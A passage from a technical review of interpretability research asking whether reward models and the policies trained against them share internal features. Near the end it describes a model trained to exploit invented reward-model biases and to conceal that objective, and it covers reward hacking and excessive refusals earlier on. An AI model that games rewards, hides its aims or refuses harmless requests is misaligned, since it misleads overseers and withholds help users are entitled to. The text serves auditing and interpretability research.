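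The base model was the same in both cases, so the labels caused the change. Together with the label swaps in the *SAFER* study, this shows that a modest number of labels can determine how a reward model treats safety. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" persisted, probably because few preference pairs compare abstract nouns, whereas LMArena contains many direct choices between refusing and complying.

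It is less clear where the preference for formatting comes from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers four reward models built from different Gemma and Llama models, all trained on Skywork's data. In a sample of that data, when only one of the two responses had a list or similar structure, labellers chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. In test pairs that differed mainly in structure, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time.

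The reward models could produce this result without exaggerating the labellers' preference. A Bradley-Terry model that had learned the 65.5 per cent preference exactly would score structure 0.64 higher and, if nothing else differed, would rank the structured response first every time. As with the counts of web addresses in HH-RLHF, the data are enough to explain the direction of the preference, but they don't rule out a contribution from the base models. The study's fine-tuning on counterfactual examples made reward models less biased on average, which shows that new data can change such preferences but not where they first came from.

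### Which source matters for which preference

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) varied both the base model and the preference data. The base model had a very large effect in mathematics, where reward models made from Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed ones made from Llama models ten times as large. Skywork's data helped most with safety and staying on topic, while the Tulu data helped most with factual accuracy. The benchmark measures accuracy rather than taste, but these results also suggest that the relative influence of pretraining and preference data differs from one property to another.

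Policies show a similar mixture of influences from pretraining and preference data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, had policies choose what to tell someone about, for example, a bad cake, and estimated how much weight they gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets with two methods, eight runs in all. The dataset that stressed truthfulness pushed both models towards informative answers, and HH-RLHF pushed both towards kind ones. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

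The exception was how informative, as opposed to kind, the policies tried to appear. All four policies trained by reinforcement learning ended up at about the same point on this measure, while Qwen and Llama stayed apart when trained with direct preference optimisation. The four reinforcement learning runs shared one reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain why they converged. This is a hint that a policy can take on a reward model's preference despite having a different origin, but Murthy and colleagues didn't test other reward models.

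A shared origin can also affect how well policy training works. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Most decent reward models from the policy's lineage raised its average score on nine tasks from 54 to about 60. High-scoring reward models made from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B often failed to help, so sharing a pretrained model with the policy was evidently not enough.

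The same kind of reward model worked well for choosing the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy, so it could judge the policy's initial writing. The trouble seems to begin as training changes that writing. Shared features could keep a reward model reliable at that stage, but so could greater familiarity with the policy's style.

None of these studies identifies an internal feature that a reward model and a policy share. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compare outputs, and Movva and colleagues found their features in embeddings from a third model. A feature labelled "refusal" in those embeddings may be unrelated to a feature with the same label in a reward model.

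A good test would be to train two reward models from one base model, one on the original LMArena votes and one on the reversed votes, and find the refusal feature in each. If reward training reuses existing features, the feature should have the same direction in both models but reward weights of opposite sign. If training builds new late features, the feature's direction should also differ between the models. Ablating the feature's counterpart in policies trained against each reward model would then show whether it also controls how often they refuse.

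## How alignment training changes a policy's features

If reward training mostly gives existing features new weights, policy training might do something similar. A policy could write more bold text because an existing feature is active more often, without gaining any new features. Since 2025, several teams have used crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two or more models, to look for new features in trained policies.

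These studies provide little direct evidence about whether reward models and policies share features, because very few of the policies they examine were trained against a learned reward model. A policy can also learn from preference pairs or from a program that checks answers. A program that compares an answer with the known solution has no internal features for the policy to share.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learned versions of one model

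Shi and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned the supervised version on worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with the right final answer. They trained the other version with reinforcement learning, rewarding its own solutions when the final answer matched the known one, so they used no learned reward model.

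They then trained the three-model crosscoder described earlier on the middle layers of the base model and both tuned versions. Each feature has one direction per model, and its attribution score for a model is the size of that model's direction (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) divided by the total size of all three. If the sizes are 1.0 in the base model, 2.6 in the supervised version and 0.9 in the reinforcement learning version, the scores are 0.22, 0.58 and 0.20, so the feature belongs mainly to the supervised version. Two separate crosscoders, each comparing one tuned version with the base model, could not show whether both tuned versions share a feature that the base model lacks.

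The supervised versions had far more features with high attribution scores than the reinforcement-learned versions. In the two-model comparisons, most features had about the same size in the base model and the tuned one, but after supervised training some features remained only in the base model. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Supervised training also caused more forgetting. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after supervised training but only to 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

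Reinforcement learning changed the features little, even though Shi and colleagues had switched off the KL penalty, which normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. But besides using a different training signal, the supervised runs had a learning rate fifty times higher and trained on another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning runs trained on the model's own. Either difference could have produced some of the extra features.

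The paper also compares the 50 most model-specific features at five points in training. In the supervised model, many features stayed on the list from an early checkpoint onward, while the reinforcement-learned model's list changed almost completely between neighbouring checkpoints. However, each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and the paper warns that the same feature number can mean different things in separately trained crosscoders. If reinforcement learning produces hardly any model-specific features, noise could also determine which 50 rank highest.

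The intervention results described earlier need a similar qualification. Shi and colleagues switched features off in the reinforcement-learned model and amplified them in the base model, but tested both only on questions that the trained model had got right and the base model wrong. On those questions, the trained model's score could only fall and the base model's could only rise. In OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, a model that swapped its wrong answer for another at random would be right a third of the time. Amplifying the features corrected 36 per cent of the answers in the smaller model and 12.5 per cent in the larger one. The paper reports no run with random features, so the experiment doesn't establish that these particular features matter.

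### Six ways of learning from preferences

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* is closer to the subject because its policies learned from preference data. It applies six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using different versions of one public dataset, UltraFeedback. Its "base models" are released models that had already been instruction-tuned.

The researchers first trained a linear probe to use a model's activations to pick the preferred response. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent at the best layer.

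| Method | What the policy learns from | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| PPO | Scores for its own responses | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | Scores relative to other responses to the prompt | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| SimPO | Preference pairs, with no reference model | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
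| ORPO | Preference pairs, with supervised fine-tuning | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |

PPO would normally need a learned reward model, but the paper doesn't name one. Its GRPO settings include separate weights for chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that the reward was calculated from the dataset's own labels. So at most one of the six methods, PPO, is directly relevant to the question, and it barely changed the probe's accuracy. It also barely changed Llama's average quality score from an AI judge, which went from 6.33 to 6.23. The features may have stayed the same because PPO trained the model so little.

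The researchers then trained crosscoders on each model before and after alignment, and sorted the features into shared, base-only and aligned-only. Every method kept most of the original features, and KTO and ORPO had the most shared features. DPO rotated many of the shared features away from their old directions, and ORPO weakened many. KTO preserved them and added some aligned-only features, which the researchers credit for its high probe accuracy. PPO and SimPO changed little. Among the starting models, Qwen had the most aligned-only features, and SmolLM preserved its original features best.

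These categories are less informative than they sound. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a feature counted as aligned-only if the aligned model had more than 0.50 of the feature's total length across both models. A feature with a length of 1.00 before training and 1.02 afterwards would have a share of 0.505 and count as aligned-only, although both models have it almost equally. Minder and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. The crosscoders also used activations from the final token of the prompt, before the response begins, and 94 to 97 per cent of their features were dead.

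Llama's features may have weakened under ORPO because training damaged the model, whose quality score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The learning rate for ORPO was ten times that for DPO, SimPO and KTO. Overall, the study is decent evidence that preference training keeps most features, but not that it adds new ones.

### A single feature for tool calls

The changes from reinforcement learning can also look very concentrated. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call external tools in a fixed format. They describe the training signal as execution feedback, so the reward again came from checking the output, not from a learned reward model.

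They used a dedicated feature crosscoder, a design from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* for comparing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and shared features. Their dictionary had 8,192 features, with a tenth reserved for each model. The design fixes the base-model directions of the trained model's 819 reserved features at zero, so those features can only represent the trained model.

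To steer the trained model, the researchers amplified a feature's contribution to the residual stream:

h′ = h + (α − 1) · f · d

Setting α to 32 adds 31 times the feature's existing contribution. On 40 test prompts, amplifying one reserved feature raised tool correctness by 65 points (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 82). Amplifying one feature in an ordinary crosscoder raised it by 47.5 points, and the best result with that crosscoder, 70 points, required 33 features. Reserving features therefore concentrated the effect in fewer features but did not increase the maximum.

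A response passes the tool correctness measure if it names any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request. In the paper's example, the prompt lists seven tools but contains no clear request. Before steering, the model sensibly asks what the user wants. After steering, it invents a request to split a list of numbers and calls the matching tool, which counts as a success. The feature is active on formatting markers around tool calls, so it probably controls how readily the model starts a call rather than how well it chooses a tool.

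Merely replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction also raised average tool correctness from 19 to 50 per cent, with an increase for all 48 crosscoders in the study. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction removes noise. Half of the crosscoders' training samples were tool-use examples, so the reconstruction may also push activations towards their typical values before a tool call.

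In the base model, reconstruction raised tool correctness from 0 to 6.8 per cent, although the model never produced the required format. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the ability lies in shared features. They don't claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability it completely lacked, and they did not test how often a better prompt would get the base model to use tools. The single feature is an effective way to control a trained behaviour, but the design made it exclusive, so the "exclusive" label is not evidence that the feature is new.

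### How a shared feature can look new

An ordinary crosscoder doesn't reserve features for either model, but its training penalty can make features that both models share look exclusive to one of them. Minder and colleagues trace this to two causes.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on some text and truly contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder picks a length a that minimises

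(true length − a)² + λa

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ at 1, the lengths become 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 40 per cent of the strength.

The second cause, latent decoupling, can occur without a difference in strength. ("Latent" is another word for a feature.) A shared feature of strength f with a length of 1 in each model adds f · (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead learn two copies, one for each model, that are always active together. Each copy adds f, so the total is again 2f, and the penalty doesn't favour the single shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the two copies, they look like one concept that chat training removed and another that it added.

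Latent scaling is a test for both problems. It takes the feature's direction in the chat model, d′, and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations:

choose β to minimise the sum of ‖β · f · d′ − h‖² over many tokens

A second fit, to the chat model's activations h′, gives β′. The ratio β/β′ is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both models. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and β′ is 1.0/0.5 = 2, so the ratio is 0.4, which is the feature's true relative strength.

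Minder and colleagues tell the causes apart by repeating the fit on two parts of the base model's activation, the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. If the feature shows up in the missed part, the penalty has shrunk it. If it shows up in the reconstruction, other features have replaced it.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so weak directions need not shrink to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two copies, because they would take up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's apparently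 chat-specific features passed the test.

They also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's usual ones. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most one-sided lengths into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original penalty, ranking features by length did not identify the important ones.

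The features that survived respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences, among other things. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The surviving features are the best evidence in these studies that tuning adds new ones. Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 with supervised fine-tuning and then with a learned reward model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

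Even these features might not be new. The base model could have a refusal feature that is active when a character in a novel says no. If chat training makes the same feature active on dangerous questions, a crosscoder would find it active on those questions only in the chat model and might class it as chat-specific. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different text.

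### Which studies guarded against false differences

| Study | Training signal | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Checkable answers, or worked solutions for the supervised version | None reported |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | Preference data, no reward model named | Top-K selection, and 6 per cent of features forced to be shared |
| Shportko and colleagues | Execution feedback | Top-K selection, but the dedicated crosscoders impose exclusivity |
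| Minder and colleagues | Chat training that included a learned reward model | BatchTopK and latent scaling |

The missing safeguard makes Shi and colleagues' result for supervised training less certain than their result for reinforcement learning. The original penalty creates false exclusive features, and it creates more of them when training has changed the strength of many features, so it could have inflated the count for supervised training. It would not explain why reinforcement learning produced so few.

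However, crosscoders may miss small but genuine new features. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by members of the same team as the Gemma study, argues that crosscoders favour shared features even with BatchTopK, because one shared feature helps to reconstruct two models. The researchers instead trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, h′ − h. Its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the gap in predictions, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also recovered 60 per cent, so the error may contain new features even when the crosscoder finds none.

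### A teacher in place of the reward model

The most direct test would be to train one crosscoder on a reward model, the policy trained against it, and the model both came from. No arXiv preprint seems to describe such a crosscoder, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest result is in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which uses a teacher in place of the reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher, usually a stronger language model, scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token.

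As derived earlier, training on a reward with a KL penalty amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy. On-policy distillation usually minimises KL(π ‖ teacher), so the teacher takes the place of π*. The teacher is not a learned reward model, however, because it predicts tokens just as the student does.

Yu and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with three different teachers. For each teacher they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. A crosscoder computes only one strength per feature for all three models, which hides changes in when each model uses a feature. To get around this, they put one version of the student into both student slots:

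feature strengths = σ((W₁ + W₂)h + W₃h_T + b)

Here h is the activation of the chosen student, h_T is the teacher's activation on the same token, the W matrices are the encoder's weights for the three slots, and σ selects the active features. Swapping the trained student for the untrained one changes only h, so any change in the active features must come from the student. This partly solves the problem of old features that are active on new text.

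In all three settings, the trained student had at most half of any feature's attribution score. Every feature that was active at least ten times in one version of the student also appeared in the other. For 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of the frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20 per cent. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student learned none of them.

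One of the teachers was the original student after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it had no features mainly of its own either. This supports the safer half of Shi and colleagues' finding, this time with a BatchTopK crosscoder. With this teacher, the features that changed most included several for words that steer a chain of reasoning:

| Feature is active on | Change in student after distillation | Difference between teacher and original student |
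|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So" and "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe" and "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

The student thus moved almost all the way to the teacher's pattern of feature use, relying on features it already had. The result is less informative for the teacher R1-7B, because its student's predictions hardly changed during training.

Yu and colleagues also tested supervised training by fine-tuning a different student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on its teacher's solutions before distillation. This raised its final average accuracy on competition mathematics from 17.6 to 22.0 per cent without adding any features. Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast with Shi and colleagues' results to the source of the training text, because their own text came from the teacher that later guided distillation. The two studies also used different kinds of crosscoder, so the original penalty could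 explain part of the contrast.

To test whether the change in feature use caused the improvement, the researchers took the activation changes produced by the extra fine-tuning and added them to a student model that had not received it. Its accuracy rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent that the student with the extra training scored on the same test. When they applied the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy was 15.9 per cent. The benefit was small, with a wide confidence interval of 0.5 to 6.0 points, but removing the changes from the student with the extra training lowered its accuracy by a similar amount. Unlike the experiment by Shi and colleagues, this one used whole test sets and included a control that changed the wrong features.

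These results suggest that policies reuse existing features rather than develop new ones. But a reward model doesn't have to predict tokens, so it could still differ from its policy more than a teacher differs from its student. The crosscoders of Shi, Minder, Yu and their colleagues also covered only middle layers. If reward models develop their own features in later layers, as the late-divergence view holds, a middle-layer crosscoder would miss them.

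## Reward information inside the policy

Crosscoders show which of a policy's features changed during training, but not whether the policy now represents the reward itself. A policy has no reward head, so there is no vector w to measure its features against. Researchers have therefore trained probes on policies' activations, fitted new reward networks to policies' responses, and audited a policy that had learned facts about reward models. They found information about reward in each case, but none of them looked for the same features in the reward model.

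### Recovering a reward for single words

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, using a reward simple enough to check word by word. VADER, a public word list, gives each word a sentiment value between −4 and 4, averaged over ten people's ratings. The reward for a text is the sum of its words' values divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10. A review whose only listed words are "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) gets a reward of 1.2. They trained three small open models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, to continue film reviews under this reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model.

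In the project's first version, a blog post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues compared a tuned policy with its base model. They trained two dictionaries of different sizes on each model, kept the features found in both, and had GPT-4 describe the 50 that matched best. In one experiment, the reward came from a sentiment classifier, a simple kind of learned reward model. In the tuned Pythia-70m, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model. They thought 13 was improbably high for a general language model and suspected that the film reviews used as input were skewing GPT-4's descriptions. The same skew could explain part of the 21. They do not describe a dictionary for the classifier, which would have let them compare the reward model directly with its policy.

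The later version dropped the base model and trained dictionaries only on the tuned one, at the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most. To extract the learned reward, the researchers built triples of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured the distance between the dictionary's outputs for "great" and "okay", and trained a linear probe to predict this distance using only the output for "great". For "awful", they put a minus sign in front of the distance. Because a distance is never negative, only the size of the sentiment came from the policy, and the researchers supplied its direction.

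| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | GPT-Neo-125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between probe and word list | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Positive words given the right sign, per cent | 81.4 | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Negative words given the right sign, per cent | 92.2 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Average reward before and after ablation | 2.07 → 1.96 | 1.95 → 1.69 | 1.43 → 1.43 |

The correlation is Kendall's, the share of word pairs that the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Even the best of the three values, 0.093, means that the probe ordered only about 55 per cent of pairs correctly, and it is the only one that is statistically significant. The probes got the signs right much more often, but they had learned the signs from the researchers' labels, and an untuned language model also represents "marvelous" and "dreadful" differently.

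Marks and colleagues zeroed the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The reward fell by 13 per cent in one model, 5 per cent in another and not at all in the third. Removing the same number of random features would show how much of the drop came from general damage to the model.

They also tuned these models and Gemma 2B by direct preference optimisation, once on HH-RLHF and once on a dataset where toxic answers are preferred. Probes then classified rewritten texts as rewarded or penalised, and were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time in all eight cases. The probes did equally well for both goals, although the goals are nearly opposite and the researchers swapped the labels for the toxic one. Any working language model will have different activations on toxic and harmless text, so a probe can learn either set of labels regardless of what the policy has learned to prefer.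 A probe on the base model would have tested this. A further limit, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method doesn't explain how the features affect the feedback.

### Coordinates that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a different quantity, a policy's expected reward. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

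Their value probe V is a small network that takes one layer's activation at a token and predicts the final reward. It learns by reducing two errors:

error during the response = γ · V(next token) − V(this token)

error at the end = actual reward − V(last token)

Here γ is a constant just below 1. If the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over a step, the error is about +0.2. If the response ends at 0.8 and the answer is wrong, the error is −0.8. This is temporal difference learning, which makes each prediction consistent with the next one.

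The researchers then tested the probe at the end of the prompt, before the policy had written anything. They removed the activation's entries one group at a time, starting with those with the smallest probe weights. Even with 99 per cent of the entries gone, the probe predicted about as well whether the policy would succeed. They call the remaining entries value neurons, although each is a single coordinate of the residual stream, not a neuron in an MLP. A few coordinates are therefore enough for the prediction, but the others may also carry the information, because an estimate of difficulty could be spread over the whole vector and still be recoverable from 1 per cent of it.

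Across four models and two benchmarks, the probes predicted only modestly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.5 for guessing. Question length alone gave 0.62, and in the smallest model it did better than the probe on both benchmarks. The comparison also favours the probe, because Xu and colleagues report its result at the best pruning level.

They also searched for coordinates that track surprises, which they call dopamine neurons after the brain cells that respond when a reward differs from what an animal expected. At first they picked coordinates that were high when the policy unexpectedly succeeded and low when it unexpectedly failed. In the revised paper they trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the chance of success, then pruned it as before. Coordinate 1517 in layer 5 rises sharply where the policy finds a key step and falls where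 it makes a mistake. The pattern looks clearer in plots of single responses than in the average result, where the rank correlation across layers is 0.28 at the best setting.

The signal is still useful. At each paragraph, Xu and colleagues generated four continuations and kept the one the second probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when they chose at random.

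### What the ablations can establish

In one experiment, researchers set the top 1 per cent of value coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo. The unmodified model solves 75.2 per cent of MATH500.

| Layer | Accuracy without value coordinates | Accuracy without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

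Random coordinates are a weak control because a random 1 per cent would mostly miss the few coordinates in transformers with unusually large or influential activations. The revised paper therefore adds four comparisons with known outliers, all in layer 2. The largest drop in accuracy among these was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. Intervening on the value coordinates also affected performance beyond mathematics, lowering accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent.

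The coordinates are important to the model, but not necessarily because they carry value. A policy that lost only its estimate of success should still be able to do algebra. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent suggests that the ablation broke something more basic, perhaps the ability to write coherent text. Heimersheim and Nanda see this risk in setting activations to zero. To guard against it, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ablations that use zeros, average values and values from an alternative input, and its main result holds with all three. The same check would help here, as would a measure of how fluently the ablated model writes.

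Xu and colleagues now describe their interventions as preliminary. They list large activations and probe stability as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication that improved their understanding of the results.

The comparison with the base model is more relevant to shared features. The researchers trained separate value probes on Qwen2.5-7B and on two policies that different teams had made from it, then compared the top 1 per cent of coordinates in layers 2 to 4. The overlap, measured as the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.28 and 0.29 for the base model against each policy, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. With 36 coordinates per model, the base model shared about 16 with each policy. The two policies overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.24, as one would expect if both had inherited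 the coordinates from the base model and then changed in different ways.

Reinforcement learning therefore didn't create this information from nothing. Both policies got their rewards from checkable answers, not from a learned reward model, so the coordinates cannot be a copy of a reward model's features.

### Why predicting success differs from scoring a response

A reward model scores one response, whereas a value estimate at the end of the prompt is an average:

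V(x) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses y

Suppose a policy gets an arithmetic question right 95 per cent of the time. Before it writes anything, its value estimate should be about 0.95, whether the response it goes on to write is right or wrong. In a reward model, a feature that depended only on the prompt in this way would cancel out when two responses to that prompt are compared. The coordinates that predict success from the prompt are therefore poor candidates for the features that make a reward model score one response higher than another.

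An estimate made at the end of the response is closer to a reward model's task. Xu and colleagues also trained probes at that point, and the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8 in four models on Minerva Math, a set of technical problems. A probe of this kind is itself a small reward model attached to a policy's activations. SparseRM, described earlier, predicted people's preferences from a language model in much the same way. Both results show that the information is available, but not that the policy uses it when it writes.

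The value signal also differs from the implicit reward, which is the log-probability ratio between a tuned model and its base model. When Xu and colleagues used that ratio to choose between continuations, their average accuracy was 63.5 per cent, lower than when they chose at random.

A test for shared features would need a reward model and a policy built from the same base model. Qwen's process reward model for mathematics and the instruction-tuned model it came from would be a suitable pair, because process rewards, like value estimates, apply to unfinished solutions. Researchers could find the value coordinates in the policy, ablate the same coordinates in the reward model and check whether its step scores still distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

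### Fitting a new reward network to the policy's responses

The responses themselves also contain evidence about the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it in *IR3*, a method for auditing a tuned policy without access to the reward model that trained it. For each prompt they take one response from the tuned policy and four from the model it started as, the baseline. A new network R then learns to pick out the tuned policy's response by minimising

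loss = −log [ exp R(y⁺) / (exp R(y⁺) + exp R(y₁) + … + exp R(y₄)) ]

where y⁺ is the tuned policy's response and y₁ to y₄ are the baseline's. If R gives all five the same score, the tuned response gets a probability of 20 per cent and the loss is 1.61. If R gives it 2 and the others 0, the probability is 65 per cent and the loss is 0.43.

This recovers a reward because the optimal policy satisfies π(y)/π₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Given five texts, the chance that a particular one came from the tuned policy is proportional to this ratio, and Z cancels because it is the same for all five. The network with the lowest loss therefore computes r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. Training the network requires only samples from the two models, whereas calculating the log-probability ratio directly requires their probabilities.

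To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained policies from Llama 2 7B against five known reward models and compared the fitted scores with the real ones. The five rank correlations ranged from 0.81, for ArmoRM, to 0.89, the figure given in the abstract, with a mean of about 0.86. The fitted and real rewards gave the same ranking for 86 per cent of response pairs. The researchers also trained new policies on the fitted rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to those of the original policies in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, so the two were close to equal in quality.

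They then train a TopK autoencoder on the fitted network's last activation, h. Its loss has an extra term:

(w·h − w·ĥ)²

where ĥ is the reconstruction and w is the fitted network's own reward head. The term penalises errors along w, which ordinary autoencoder training can neglect. The researchers then use reward weights to split the score into contributions from features.

### The hacking index

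To find features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues start from 100 to 500 examples of a known kind of hacking, such as padded answers. They compute an index for each feature:

hacking index = (average contribution on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

They flag a feature if its index exceeds 2.0 and its average contribution on the hacked examples is positive. Suppose a padding feature usually adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.6 on hacked examples. Its index is 2.5, so they flag it. Now suppose a helpfulness feature usually adds 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 1.7 on hacked examples. It contributes more than the padding feature, but its index is only 0.4, so they don't flag it.

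For length, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding according to GPT-4o's labels. For excessive refusals, it flagged 19, covering stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The researchers used the summed contributions of the flagged features to detect new hacked responses. The table gives the AUC. The simple rules are specific to each kind of hacking, such as length for padded answers.

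| Kind of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features score 0.86 to 0.91 and the alternatives 0.58 to 0.79, but labelled examples were used only for the flagged features. A simple text classifier trained on the same few hundred examples would have been a stronger baseline.

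The index can also flag features that reflect the subject of the examples rather than the fault. If most of the examples of excessive refusal came from questions about weapons, a feature for weapons could exceed the threshold. The researchers' significance test compares the hacked examples with random samples of general text, which guards against chance, but a feature that reflected only a difference in subject would easily pass.

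### Why these features belong to a third network

The fitted reward is a separate network with about 98 million parameters that takes a language model's representations as input. Its features come from neither the policy nor the original reward model. It learned only to reproduce a difference between two sets of texts, and many networks could do that with different features.

In one of their own checks, Beigi and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 7B model that supplies the representations with Mistral 7B, and the correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. Scores can therefore agree closely even when the underlying model comes from another family. If the fitted network has a feature for unnecessary caveats, developers learn that tuning made the policy write more of them. They don't learn whether the policy has one feature that produces caveats or many. They also don't learn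 whether the original reward model gave caveats a positive weight, because caveats might have accompanied something else that it rewarded.

The features can still help to repair a policy. When the researchers subtracted the flagged contributions from the reward, with an added penalty, and trained the policy further, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The features only have to describe the right property of the text for this to work, because training can change the policy in any way that raises the corrected score.

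Researchers could connect the three networks by running the same responses through all of them and correlating their feature activations. They could then ablate the most closely matched features in the policy and the original reward model. Beigi and colleagues knew both of these networks in their tests, so they could have run this experiment.

### A policy that knows about reward models

A policy can also represent reward models as a subject, like chemistry or chess. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a policy built to do so. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit that it aimed to satisfy reward models. It also exploited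 the other five. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour, since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours.

Four teams that didn't know about the training then tried to explain the policy's behaviour. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. They gave the policy the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the sparse autoencoder features this activated, and found one that was most active on training documents about reward model biases.

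Anthropic then used the same sentence as the query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the query. This found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the autoencoder's result needn't have depended on knowledge that the policy was hiding.

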